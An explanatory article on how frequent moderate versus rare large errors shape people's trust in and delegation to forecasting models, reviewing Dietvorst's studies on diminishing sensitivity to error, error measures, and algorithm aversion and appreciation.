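# Frequent moderate errors or rare large ones: how the pattern of AI error affects trust and delegation

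## What are the two kinds of error, and how is reliance measured?

Many people now use systems that forecast a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, next month's sales or the length of a drive. All of these systems are sometimes wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people respond to the errors, especially why some people stop using a system that would still serve them better than their own judgement. Two systems with the same average size of error can fail in very different ways.

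Two hypothetical forecasters each predict the day's high temperature for ten days. The steady forecaster is off by 2 degrees every day. The mostly exact forecaster gets nine days exactly right and misses the tenth by 20 degrees. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) defines prediction error as the absolute difference between a prediction and the outcome, so 2 degrees too warm and 2 degrees too cold count the same.

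Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, which is 20/10, or 2, for both the steady forecaster and the mostly exact one. Mean squared error squares each error before averaging, so large misses count disproportionately. The steady forecaster's ten errors of 2 become ten 4s, which average 4. The mostly exact forecaster has nine zeros and one 400, which average 40. A user who only counts exactly right forecasts will score the steady forecaster at 0% and the mostly exact one at 90%.

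| Measure over ten forecasts | Steady forecaster | Mostly exact forecaster | Better record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Mean squared error | 4 | 40 | Steady |
| Share of exact forecasts | 0% | 90% | Mostly exact |

With ten forecasts and an average miss of 2 degrees, the contrast between the two forecasters is as large as possible. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017), in the *Eos* article *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, give the limits for the square root of the mean squared error, which is in degrees. Its minimum is the mean absolute error, reached only when every miss is the same size. Its maximum is the mean absolute error times the square root of the number of forecasts, reached only when a single forecast contains all the error. Here the limits are 2 and about 6.3 degrees, with one forecaster at each.

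Willmott and his co-authors think squaring may give outliers more weight than they deserve, and want scientists to report mean absolute error instead. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, replies that neither measure is inherently better. Squared error is the right choice when errors follow the normal bell curve, and absolute error when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Choosing the measure this way helps a statistician find the model that is most likely given the data, but which of the two forecasters a person would rather have depends on that person's penalty function, the rule for how bad an error of each size is.

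The choice of measure also affects which errors a model makes, because developers build models to minimise a particular measure. Dietvorst's example is a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, most often 5. A model that always predicts the mean, 3.2, has the lowest mean squared error but is never exactly right. A model that always predicts 5 is exactly right as often as possible, but is off by 5 whenever a 0 comes up.

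### Frequency, size and average

The steady forecaster makes *frequent moderate errors*, meaning most forecasts miss by a modest amount. Some papers call this "continuous" error. The mostly exact forecaster makes *rare large errors*, meaning most forecasts are exact or nearly so and a few miss by a lot.

If all of a forecaster's misses are the same size, the mean absolute error is the frequency of misses times their size, which is 1 × 2 for the steady forecaster and 0.1 × 20 for the mostly exact one. An experiment therefore can't vary the size of misses alone without also changing the average error. Suppose a researcher compares a model that misses by 2 one time in ten with a model that misses by 20 one time in ten, and people abandon the model with the bigger misses. They may dislike big misses, but they may also have noticed that its average error is ten times as high. Holding the average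 fixed rules out that second explanation, but then bigger misses have to be rarer, so the experiment can only show how people trade frequency against size, and not how much either matters alone.

It is hard to keep the average error the same while changing its pattern. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people forecast how much water two fictional crops would need, one easy to predict and one hard. For some participants, a random error between −5 and 5 affected every round. For others, the error was zero in 80% of rounds and otherwise fell anywhere between −27 and 27. The expected size of the error is nearly the same in both cases, about 2.5 and 2.7. In the practice rounds, however, the best AI system in the study was off by an average of about 2.6 under the frequent moderate errors and about 3.6 under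 the rare large ones, so participants in the rare-error group practised with a somewhat less accurate system.

The meaning of "rare" also varies. It means one forecast in ten in the temperature example and one in five in the rounds just described. In another part of the same experiment, the "rare" error occurred half the time, which Erlei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Random and systematic error

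A forecaster can make two kinds of error. *Random error* comes from unpredictable events, so no forecaster can avoid it. *Systematic error* comes from a fault in the forecaster's model, and a better model would avoid it.

The crop experiment has both random and systematic error. Each crop's water need follows a fixed formula based on sunshine, temperature and wind, plus a random error. The best possible AI system uses this formula, so its only errors are random, and nobody can beat it in the long run. To create systematic error, Erlei and colleagues gave some participants an AI system with an extra fault on one of the crops. The fault either added 24 or 30 units in half of the rounds or added 10 to 17 units in every round.

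A fault of this kind affects only the AI's forecasts. Random error affects the human forecaster's too, and it can change how people judge their own forecasting. On the harder crop, participants who faced frequent moderate random errors rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.08 on a five-point scale, against 2.42 for those who faced rare large ones. Yet their forecasts were more accurate, with an average miss of about 12 against nearly 14. The researchers think confidence was lower because constant noise stops people from finding a rule of thumb, or from feeling that they have found one, while rare noise leaves four rounds in five clean enough to learn from.

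If people delegate more forecasts to an AI system in a noisy setting, they may think better of the AI or worse of themselves. Researchers need separate ratings of both to tell which. Outside the laboratory, there is also the problem that a user who sees one forecast miss by 20 degrees usually cannot tell whether a freak storm or a broken model caused the error.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

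Researchers, like people generally, have often used "trust" for both a feeling and an action. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, argues for keeping the two apart. It uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Trust* is therefore a stated belief that a system is dependable, while *reliance* is how far a person's behaviour follows the system's output. Either can occur without the other. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice from AI systems despite reservations about them.

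*Delegation* is a stricter form of reliance, in which a person hands over the decision without seeing or changing the system's answer first. Someone who sees a forecast of 45 degrees Celsius for a January day in Oslo can reject it, but someone who has delegated the decision can't. An error of 2 degrees is hard to spot even when the person sees the forecast, so seeing the answer first should help much more against rare large errors than against frequent moderate ones, at least where people know enough to recognise an absurd number.

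### How researchers measure them

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Participants typically rate a dozen or so statements, and the researcher combines the ratings into one score. Forecasting studies often add narrower questions. In one study in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants how far off they thought a statistical model was on average, how many of 50 forecasts it would get perfectly right, and how likely it was to make "a really bad estimate". A single trust score mixes these beliefs together, even though a person could think the two temperature forecasters have the same average error and still answer the other two questions very differently for each.

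When people see the forecast before they decide, researchers can measure the weight they give to it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people make an estimate, shown them advice, and let them revise. The measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds". Someone who moved from 143 to 153 pounds had moved halfway to the advice, and so gave it a weight of 50%. Ignoring the advice counted as 0%, and adopting it fully counted as 100%. The formula is undefined when the first guess already matches the advice, and it does not measure whether the advice deserved the weight it was given.

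*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) addresses that last problem by reviewing 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is correct and reject it when it is not. Simpler measures, such as how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, cannot show this. But the review's categories treat each piece of advice as either correct or incorrect, which suits a diagnosis better than a temperature forecast. The steady forecaster's ten forecasts all count as wrong by a strict standard, but they all count as right if the researcher accepts anything within 2 degrees.

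Research on error patterns most often measures reliance with a paid choice. In their 2015 study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants whether their own estimates or the model's should determine their bonuses in all ten paid rounds. Erlei and colleagues let people choose again in every round and for each crop, without showing them the AI's forecast. Money gives people a reason to choose the forecaster they think is better, but the payment rule also introduces its own penalty function. The main task in the 2015 study paid a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentile points of the truth. Under a similar rule for temperatures, with a dollar for each forecast within 5 degrees, the steady forecaster would earn $10 and the mostly exact one $9. If only exact forecasts paid, the steady forecaster would earn nothing and the mostly exact one would still earn $9.

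A participant who picks the better-paid pattern may therefore be following the payment rule rather than showing a preference about errors. An experiment in Dietvorst's 2025 paper avoids this problem by making both patterns pay the same on average. Participants lost ten cents of a one-dollar bonus for each unit of error, so they would earn an average of 90 cents with either a model that was always off by 1 or a model that was exact half the time and off by 2 otherwise.

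### Why the measures can disagree

Trust ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants' trust in the system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Scharowski and colleagues list other factors that affect reliance, including workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and co-workers in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

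In one case from the crop experiment, the two measures even moved in opposite directions. In the setting with rare random errors, participants delegated 71% of their forecasts for the harder crop when the AI system was as good as possible on both crops. When the system had a systematic fault on the easier crop, they delegated 82% of those forecasts but rated the system as less trustworthy and less reliable. This is partly because the trust questionnaire covered the system in general, while the delegation choice concerned one crop. Still, a researcher with only the questionnaire would have got the direction of the effect on delegation wrong.

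People also differ in how good a forecaster has to be before they will use it. Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021), in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, had participants predict an investment fund's return in each round and then decide whether to invest. A human managed some of the funds and an algorithm managed others, with nearly identical returns. Two things predicted how willing participants were to invest with the algorithm rather than the human: how well they expected each to do, and the lowest expected return they would accept from each. These were uncorrelated, so two people can expect the same errors from a model and still differ in whether they use it.

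Stated preferences are not a reliable measure of reliance either. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) similarly reports that people preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's nor the human's advice changed what they did when money was at stake.

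The best-known disagreement in the field also involves different measures of reliance. *Algorithm aversion* is choosing a human forecast over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that this tendency was stronger after people had seen the algorithm err. *Algorithm appreciation*, a term from Logg and colleagues, is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm. In the photograph experiment, people moved 45% of the way towards "163 pounds" when they believed an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they believed it came from other people.

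These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with other people's advice, and their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Appreciation weakened when they let people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspect that a difference in how studies measured reliance also explains conflicting findings on whether feedback about past outcomes turns people towards algorithms or away from them. The studies on one side asked people to pick a forecaster, and those on the other measured how far people moved towards advice.

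## Why does the first unit of error count most?

A person's choice between the steady forecaster and the mostly exact one depends on how much worse a 20-degree miss seems to them than a 2-degree miss. If it seems exactly ten times as bad, the two records are equally good. If it seems worse than that, the steady forecaster is better, and if it seems less bad, the mostly exact one is. Dietvorst thinks most people see the larger miss as less than ten times as bad. He proposes that people have *diminishing sensitivity to error*, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them no more, and usually less, than the one before. If so, the first unit, which separates an exact forecast from a slightly wrong one, bothers them most.

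### Penalties as powers of the error

Dietvorst's example of a penalty function is

P(e) = e^α,

where e is the prediction error and the exponent α (alpha) sets how fast the penalty grows. If α is 2, the penalty is the squared error, so doubling the error makes it four times as bad. Any α above 1 makes large errors count more than proportionally. If α is 1, every unit of error adds the same amount. If α is between 0 and 1, each unit adds less than the one before. With α = 0.5, which takes the square root of the error, the first unit adds 1 to the penalty, the second adds 0.41 and the third adds 0.32.

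The ranking of the two temperature forecasters depends on α. The steady forecaster's average penalty is 2^α, and the mostly exact forecaster's is 20^α divided by 10. With α = 2, these are the mean squared errors of 4 and 40, so the steady forecaster's penalty is a tenth of the other's. With α = 0.5, they are 1.41 and 0.45, so the mostly exact forecaster's penalty is about a third of the other's. The two tie only when α is 1.

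The same reversal happens whenever two forecasters have the same mean absolute error but one always misses by the same amount and the other's misses vary. An α above 1 favours the constant misses, and an α below 1 favours the varying ones. People with an α below 1 would accept a higher average error in return for more exact forecasts. With α = 0.5, the mostly exact forecaster's single miss would have to reach 200 degrees before people rated the steady forecaster equally. Nobody would keep using a weather service after a miss like that, so a simple power function can't describe how people react to errors of every size.

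At the other extreme, as α approaches 0, the penalty for any miss approaches 1, while the penalty for an exact forecast stays at 0. A person at this limit cares only about how often a forecaster is exactly right. Dietvorst calls this "maximally diminishing sensitivity".

He uses the power function only as an illustration and doesn't claim that people's real penalty functions are powers, logarithms or anything else. He also assumes, for convenience, that an error is equally bad in both directions, which is often false when the forecast matters. A traveller who expects a 6:10 flight to leave at 6:30 misses it, while one who expects it to leave at 5:50 only has to wait.

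### The best single forecast

A forecaster who has to give one number needs a penalty function too. For each number they could give, they work out the penalty under every possible outcome, weight each penalty by how likely that outcome is, and add them up. The best forecast is the number with the lowest total.

Dietvorst's random number generator shows how much the answer can vary. Its outputs have a mean of 3.2, a median of 4 and a mode (the most common value) of 5. One set of 35 outputs that fits his figures has three 0s, four 1s, four 2s, six 3s, eight 4s and ten 5s. The average penalties for three possible forecasts are then:

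| Forecast | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (mean) | **2.67** | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 4 (median) | 3.31 | **1.37** | **0.99** | 0.81 |
| 5 (mode) | 5.91 | 1.80 | 1.09 | **0.77** |

The lowest penalty in each column is in bold. The median is best for absolute error, and the mode becomes best once α falls below about 2/9.

Statisticians have long known that the best forecast depends on how errors are penalized. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking someone for their "best" forecast is meaningless unless they know how it will be scored. In his simulation, a statistician knows the process behind a volatile asset price and forecasts its mean each day, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower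 absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) because the price is usually well below its mean.

When α is above 1, the best forecast for the number generator changes gradually as α rises. It is 3.32 at α = 1.5, 3.20 at α = 2 and 3.01 at α = 3, and it eventually approaches 2.5, the midpoint of the range. As α falls below 1, the best forecast stays at 4 until α reaches about 2/9, then jumps straight to 5.

Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 4 or 5. A forecast of 4.5 is always off by 0.5. A forecast of 4 is exact half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its average error is also 0.5. The first forecast makes frequent moderate errors, and the second makes less frequent but larger ones. With α = 0.5, the average penalty is 0.71 for 4.5 and 0.5 for 4.

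The argument also works with more than two outcomes. As a forecast moves from 4 to 5, its distance from each possible outcome grows or shrinks at a constant rate. If the penalty function is strictly concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly as the error grows, the average penalty forms an arch between 4 and 5. The penalty is therefore lowest at either 4 or 5, which are both possible outcomes. So people with diminishing sensitivity should forecast whole numbers when only whole numbers can occur.

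The choice of penalty function matters less when the possible outcomes form a symmetrical curve with a single peak. The mean, median and mode are then equal, so two people with very different penalty functions would give the same forecast.

### What people forecast when they know the odds

Dietvorst tested which penalty function people use by showing them lopsided distributions, where the best forecast depends on the function. In each of Studies 1a to 1d, about 250 MTurk workers saw a chart of past outcomes and predicted the next one. MTurk is an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the participants were neither professional forecasters nor a random sample of the public.

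| What participants forecast | Mean | Median | Mode | Share forecasting the mode | Mode is best if α is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted petals on a flower (0 to 5) | 3.2 | 4 | 5 | 68% | 0.22 |
| A flight's departure time | 6:18 | 6:13 | 6:10 | 41% | 0.80 |
| Lunches a colleague buys per week (0 to 5) | 2.43 | 2 | 0 and 5 | 61% | 0.59 |
| A charger's next star rating (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 4 | 5 | 63% | 0.94 |

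The shares include everyone within half a unit of the mode, though most of these people gave the mode itself. In every study, more people forecast the mode than the mean or the median. In the lunch study, 28% of participants forecast about 0 lunches and 33% about 5. Either forecast could be off by 5, whereas a forecast of 2 could be off by at most 3.

The last column shows how quickly a person's sensitivity to error must diminish for the mode to be their best forecast, if their penalty is the size of the error raised to a power α. For the charger, almost any diminishing sensitivity is enough. For the petals, α must be below 0.22, which would make an error of 5 only about 1.4 times as bad as an error of 1.

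Dietvorst chose not to pay people for accurate forecasts, because any payment rule imposes its own penalty function. Without this incentive, participants could follow their own preferences, but they also lost nothing by answering carelessly.

Confusion does not seem to explain the results. Participants in the lunch and charger studies answered three numeracy questions. In the lunch study, 70% of those who got all three right forecast a mode, against 33% of those who got none right. In the charger study, the figures were 68% and 29%. Only 15 people in the lunch study and 7 in the charger study got none right, but in both studies the share who forecast a mode rose with each additional right answer.

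*Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions* (Kröger and Pierrot, 2019) describes a separate laboratory experiment in which skill with numbers did not help explain people's forecasts when they were asked to guess the next draw. So the evidence that numerate people favour the mode more is mixed, but neither set of results suggests that people choose the mode because they are bad at maths.

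Another possibility is that people forecast the mode because it is the easiest number to read off a chart. Peterson and Miller (1964) found that people with suitable incentives could predict the mode and median accurately but struggled with the mean, according to *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019). Dietvorst tested this explanation in Study S1h by doing the calculations for participants. They chose between three models that predicted the number of spotted petals, one using the mean, one the median and one the mode. Of 250 people, 61% picked the mode, 26% the median and 13% the mean. The ease of finding the mode can't explain this preference, and neither can a liking for a particular label, since Dietvorst randomly assigned the predictions to the models' labels.

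People also favoured the mode when they supplied the odds themselves. In Studies S1f and S1g, participants forecast an outcome on a seven-point scale and separately built a chart of how likely they thought each point was. They most often forecast the mode of their own chart.

In Study S1i, 252 participants rated three possible forecasts rather than only picking a favourite. Dietvorst chose a distribution for which even someone who especially dislikes large errors would rate the mode highest, so he needed the other two ratings to distinguish between the penalty functions. Half of the participants gave ratings that fitted only diminishing sensitivity, and 10% gave ratings that fitted only increasing sensitivity, where each unit of error is worse than the last. The ratings of another 31% fitted both, and those of the remaining 9% fitted neither.

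### Were people just naming the likeliest outcome?

A person asked "how many spotted petals do you predict the next flower will have?" might take this to mean "which number is most likely?" and so answer 5, no matter how much they disliked large errors. Dietvorst accepts that this may have happened in Study 1, which gave participants no goal for their forecasts.

Study 1e does little to rule it out. About 500 people saw 27 ratings by a restaurant reviewer and predicted the next one, choosing from options half a star apart. In one group, all the past ratings were whole numbers, and 95% of people predicted a whole number. In the other, all the past ratings ended in .5, and 86% predicted another that did, so people were not just favoring whole numbers. But 80% of the first group and 74% of the second predicted the mode, which is both the most likely outcome and a possible one. Only 15% and 12%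 chose a possible outcome other than the mode.

Changing the question is a better test. Kröger and Pierrot asked some participants to guess the next draw from a known distribution, and others to give a single guess as close as possible to the next six draws. The second wording makes clear that closeness matters, and participants who saw it gave the mean or median more often, but most guesses were still near the mode. When the researchers asked other participants directly for the mean or median of the next six draws, forecasts moved toward the value requested. People can evidently report other numbers when asked, but they tend to give the mode when the question leaves the choice to them.

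Another limit of Dietvorst's evidence is that his participants made one forecast at a time. He suggests that people might care more about average error if they were setting a policy for many forecasts. The six-draw question produced a modest shift in that direction.

*What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?* (Kröger and Pierrot, 2019) also reports that most forecasts were close to the mean, median or mode, and that most of these matched the mode. Kröger and Pierrot estimate that only 5% of forecasts came from people thinking in percentiles, such as the point with half the outcomes below it. That would make the median an unnatural answer for most people, however they feel about error.

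Outside the laboratory, Dimitriadis and colleagues examined nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey that asks people what they expect their annual earnings to be in four months. The researchers could not see what odds people had in mind, so they tested the errors. If people sensibly forecast the mean, their errors should average out to zero, and if they forecast the median, they should be too high as often as too low. The answers failed the tests for the mean and the median but passed one designed for the mode. Forecasts of economic growth by the Federal Reserve's own staff passed the test for the mean but failed those for the median and the mode.

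This suggests that lay people and professional forecasters aim at different numbers, at least in these two settings, but it doesn't show why. The survey question is as open to interpretation as the one about petals, and the Fed's staff use models that statisticians usually build to predict the mean. The answers of younger people with below-median incomes also failed all the tests, so not everyone was forecasting the mode.

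### How bad each unit of error feels

In Studies 2a and 2b, Dietvorst asked about the errors directly, which avoided the problem of interpreting a forecast. About 250 people in each study read six scenarios, in random order, in which a prediction was off by 0 to 5. They rated each scenario on a nine-point scale from very unhappy to very happy.

In Study 2a, participants imagined predicting that a flower would have five spotted petals. This time, all the outcomes were equally likely. The first unit of error lowered their happiness by 2.30 points on average, and no later unit lowered it by more than 0.95. In Study 2b, a man bet that a die would land on 1, and participants rated how happy he would be. The first unit of error lowered their ratings by 5.25 points, and no later unit lowered them by more than 0.20.

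The averages for participants who passed a comprehension check show the whole pattern, with 0 as neutral:

| Size of error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals (193 people) | 3.21 | 0.69 | −0.36 | −1.03 | −1.60 | −2.11 |
| Die (248 people) | 3.41 | −1.96 | −2.15 | −2.29 | −2.46 | −2.60 |

For the petals, each unit of error lowers happiness by less than the one before. If the penalty is measured as lost happiness, a power function with α of about 0.47 comes within a tenth of a point of every average. For the die, α would have to be about 0.06, which penalizes all misses almost equally. After the first unit, ratings for the die keep falling slightly as the error grows, but the drops no longer reliably shrink.

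The averages combine people who reacted quite differently. In the petal study, 64 of 254 people (25%) treated answers as simply right or wrong, with ratings that fell only at the first unit of error. In the die study, 124 of 253 (49%) did so. Most of the others recorded several drops. Some people in the right-or-wrong group may have given the lowest rating to a miss of 1, which left them no lower rating for a miss of 5.

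The petals are a much better guide to forecasting systems than the die. A bet on a die normally either wins or loses, so a near miss is no better than a distant one, and Dietvorst suggests that the scenario made people think of gambling's all-or-nothing standards. But a temperature forecast that is off by 1 degree is nearly as useful as an exact one. The petal ratings don't fully support the title of the publisher's press release, INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026), because most people in that study minded larger errors more.

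The ratings also make it more plausible that some people in Study 1 were just naming the most likely outcome. With an α of 0.47, the best forecast for the lopsided petal distribution in Study 1a is 4, and 5 is best only if α is below 0.22. Yet 68% of people forecast 5, far more than the quarter of participants in the later study who rated all misses alike. The two studies had different participants, and an average can hide a lot of variation, but diminishing sensitivity as mild as the average rating implies would not have produced so many 5s by itself.

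Study 2 has its own weaknesses. Participants rated imaginary errors with nothing at stake. The largest error was also only 5 units, so the results don't show how people react to an error large enough to make them doubt the whole system.

### Where diminishing sensitivity might come from

Dietvorst doubts that there is a single cause, and did not design his studies to separate the candidates. One possible cause is how people perceive differences. They notice a small change in a faint light more easily than the same change in a bright one, and errors may work similarly. The difference between being off by 0 and by 2 would then be much easier to notice than the difference between being off by 20 and by 22. This could explain the ratings in Study 2, where people judged errors directly. It explains Study 1 less naturally, because participants would first have had to imagine the errors that each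 possible forecast could lead to.

Memory could have a similar effect. Someone who has watched a system make dozens of forecasts probably won't remember every error, but may remember that it was usually right, sometimes close and occasionally far off. Errors of 10 and 20 would then fall into the same category. Memory can't have had much effect in Study 1, where the chart stayed on the screen, or in Study 2, where people rated each error as they read about it. It could matter more in Dietvorst's later experiments, in which people watched a series of forecasts before choosing a model, and in everyday use of forecasting systems.

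People may also have reasons to care more about differences between small errors than between large ones. In an office sweepstake, being exact rather than off by 1 often decides who wins, while entries that are off by 20 and 22 both lose. Someone who wants to show mastery of a subject may feel that only a near-perfect forecast is good enough. These motives fit Study 1, where participants made their own forecasts, but they fit less well when people judge a machine's forecast, because their own rank and skill are not at stake.

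Finally, people may learn standards from how they are rewarded. Quizzes, bets and exams often give a full reward for the right answer and little or nothing for a near miss, and people may judge forecasts the same way. Dietvorst thinks this could also help explain Study 1. The difference between the petals and the die is further evidence for this explanation. The errors were the same size in both scenarios and mainly the setting changed, although participants also rated their own happiness in one and Jim's in the other.

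Research on physical movement gives some support to the idea that standards depend on feedback. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues, 2017), 90 people each reached for a target 500 times without seeing their hand. A computer shifted the recorded position of the hand sideways by a random amount drawn from a lopsided distribution. One group learned only whether they had hit the target and earned two cents for each hit. They came close to the aim that produced the most hits. A second group saw how far they had missed, and chose an aim that minimised squared error. A third group got both kinds of feedback and also minimised squared error, even though this meant fewer hits and less money.

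In another experiment with 30 people, Cashaback and colleagues estimated an average α of 1.99, and they cite an earlier estimate of 1.72. Both are well above 1, the reverse of what Dietvorst found. If people always perceived larger errors less keenly, their reaches should have shown it too, so these results are evidence against perception as a universal explanation. But the shifts covered only about 3 centimetres, and there is some evidence that people become less sensitive to large errors beyond that range. In addition, a person who corrects each reach by a fixed fraction of the last miss will end up aiming for the mean without having any view about how bad large errors are.

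Dietvorst says there may be kinds of forecast for which most people have constant or increasing sensitivity to error, although he has not found one yet. If the standards are learned, a good place to look would be among people who regularly find out how far off their forecasts were and lose money on every unit of error, such as shop managers who have to throw away unsold food.

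## Do people choose models that are often exactly right?

If the first unit of error bothers people most, they should prefer a model that is often exactly right and sometimes far off to one that is usually a little wrong. Dietvorst tested this in five experiments (Studies 3a to 3d and S3e), in which participants chose a forecaster and earned a bonus based on its accuracy.

People choosing between two models can't just name the most likely number, as people could in his earlier prediction tasks, and the bonus gives them a reason to care how large the errors are.

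Studies 3a, 3b and 3c share a design, and each had about 500 MTurk workers. Participants first went through nine or ten practice trials, one at a time and in random order. Each trial showed model A's estimate, model B's estimate and the correct answer. Participants then read how the bonus worked and picked one model to make the estimate in one more trial. They picked before seeing that estimate, so they were delegating. The survey software randomly assigned the labels A and B, so a preference for one letter can't explain the results.

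### Exact most of the time, with a few large misses

In Study 3a, the correct answers were 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in eight trials and 14 in one outlier trial. A mostly exact model got the eight trials right and predicted 5 in the outlier trial, so it missed by 9. A compromise model always predicted one more than the mostly exact model, so it missed by 1 in the eight trials and by 8 in the outlier trial.

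The compromise model is the straight line that minimises squared error for these nine answers. Raising every prediction by 1 shrinks the largest miss from 9 to 8, which cuts its squared error from 81 to 64. The eight new misses of 1 add only 8, so the total squared error falls from 81 to 72.

Dietvorst set the bonuses so that both models paid the same on average, just under 46 cents. An exact estimate earned 50 cents, a miss of 1 earned 49, a miss of 8 earned 21 and a miss of 9 earned 13. Of 505 participants, 437 (86.53%) chose the mostly exact model.

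Study 3b had more large misses, with the mostly exact model right in six of nine trials and off by 3, 7 and 11 in the others. The compromise model again minimised squared error, but this time it had to adjust its predictions much more to do so. It was never exactly right, and in one trial it predicted 6 when the answer was 2. Participants earned $1.21 minus one cent for each unit of squared error, so a miss of 11 wiped out the bonus. Picking the mostly exact model paid about six cents less on average, yet 438 of 502 participants (87.25%) chose it.

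| Study and model | Errors | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Average bonus | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a, mostly exact | Eight 0s, one 9 | 1.00 | 9.00 | $0.459 | 87% |
| 3a, compromise | Eight 1s, one 8 | 1.78 | 8.00 | $0.459 | 13% |
| 3b, mostly exact | Six 0s, then 3, 7, 11 | 2.33 | 19.89 | $1.011 | 87% |
| 3b, compromise | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 3.22 | 13.67 | $1.073 | 13% |

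The mostly exact model had the lower mean absolute error in both studies, so even people without diminishing sensitivity, who think every unit of error is equally bad, would choose it. Dietvorst acknowledges this for Study 3a, noting that a model with constant sensitivity would make the same predictions as the mostly exact one.

The results are compatible with an even wider range of preferences. If the penalty for an error e is e^α, the compromise model is the better choice only when α is above about 1.72 in Study 3a and about 1.45 in Study 3b. Someone with an α of 1.3, who minds large errors more than proportionally, would still choose the same model as the majority in both studies. The two studies are good evidence that most people don't judge models by squared error, where α is 2, but they can't show that α is below 1.

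Participants may have simply picked the model that was closer to the answer more often, without weighing the sizes of the errors. In both studies, that was the mostly exact model. It was closer in eight of the nine trials in Study 3a. In Study 3b it was closer in six, further away in two and tied in one.

Memory could have led participants to the same choice. If they remembered each prediction only as right, close or way off, they would remember the mostly exact model in Study 3a as right eight times and way off once, and the compromise model as close eight times and way off once. They would forget the compromise model's only advantage, which was that its largest miss was 8 instead of 9.

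### Did people knowingly give up six cents?

In Study 3b, people who chose the model that was often exactly right gave up an average of 56/9, or 6.2 cents, about 6% of the payment from the compromise model. They may not have knowingly given up money for exact predictions, because they learned the bonus rule only after the practice trials. To compare the average payments, they would have had to remember nine errors for each model, square them and add them up.

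A participant who reasoned more quickly, by expecting the next trial to be typical, would have reached the opposite answer, that the mostly exact model would pay more. That model paid the full $1.21 in six of the nine trials, and the compromise model never paid the full amount.

Almost the same share of people chose the mostly exact model in Study 3b, where it cost them six cents, as in Study 3a, where it cost nothing. They may have cared more about being right than about six cents, or they may never have noticed the difference. Either way, paying people based on squared error was not enough to make them choose the model with the lowest squared error.

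### People do not count only exact hits

A person who cared only about the number of exact predictions would also have made the popular choice in Studies 3a and 3b. Dietvorst designed Study 3c to test whether people choose this way.

One model was off by 1 in all ten trials. The other, the "sometimes perfect" model, was exact twice, off by 4 four times and off by 8 four times. Their mean absolute errors were 1.0 and 4.8. An exact estimate earned $1, a miss of 1 to 3 earned 80 cents and a miss of 4 to 8 earned 75 cents, so either model's estimates earned an average of 80 cents.

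Of 504 participants, 464 (92.06%) chose a model that was always off by one, and so never exactly right, over a model that made two exact predictions and eight large errors. This is hard to reconcile with the INFORMS press release, which describes people as valuing the chance of being exactly right more than a reduction in the size of errors. The result is better described as a preference for *near-perfect* predictions.

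Under the power function, the average penalty is 1 for the model that is always off by one and (4 × 4^α + 4 × 8^α)/10 for the sometimes-perfect model. To prefer the sometimes-perfect model, a person would have to have an α below about 0.128. At that level, an error of 8 would seem only 1.3 times as bad as an error of 1.

Fewer people appear to treat all misses alike when they choose a model than when they rate single errors. About a quarter of participants in the petal study and half in the die study rated all misses alike, but only 8% in Study 3c chose the sometimes-perfect model. The participants and tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone who is equally unhappy about any wrong answer may avoid a model that is usually off by 4 or 8.

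The payoffs in Study 3c probably made the majority larger. Choosing the model that was always off by one earned a certain 80 cents, while choosing the sometimes-perfect model gave a one-in-five chance of $1 and otherwise 75 cents. Anyone cautious about money would take the certain 80 cents, even if they didn't mind large errors.

Participants may have rejected the sometimes-perfect model not only because of the size of its errors but also because it seemed to have the relationship backwards. Its estimates fell as the correct answers rose, because the only straight line that produces its pattern of errors slopes downward. For example, it predicted 10 when the answer was 2, and 2 when the answer was 10.

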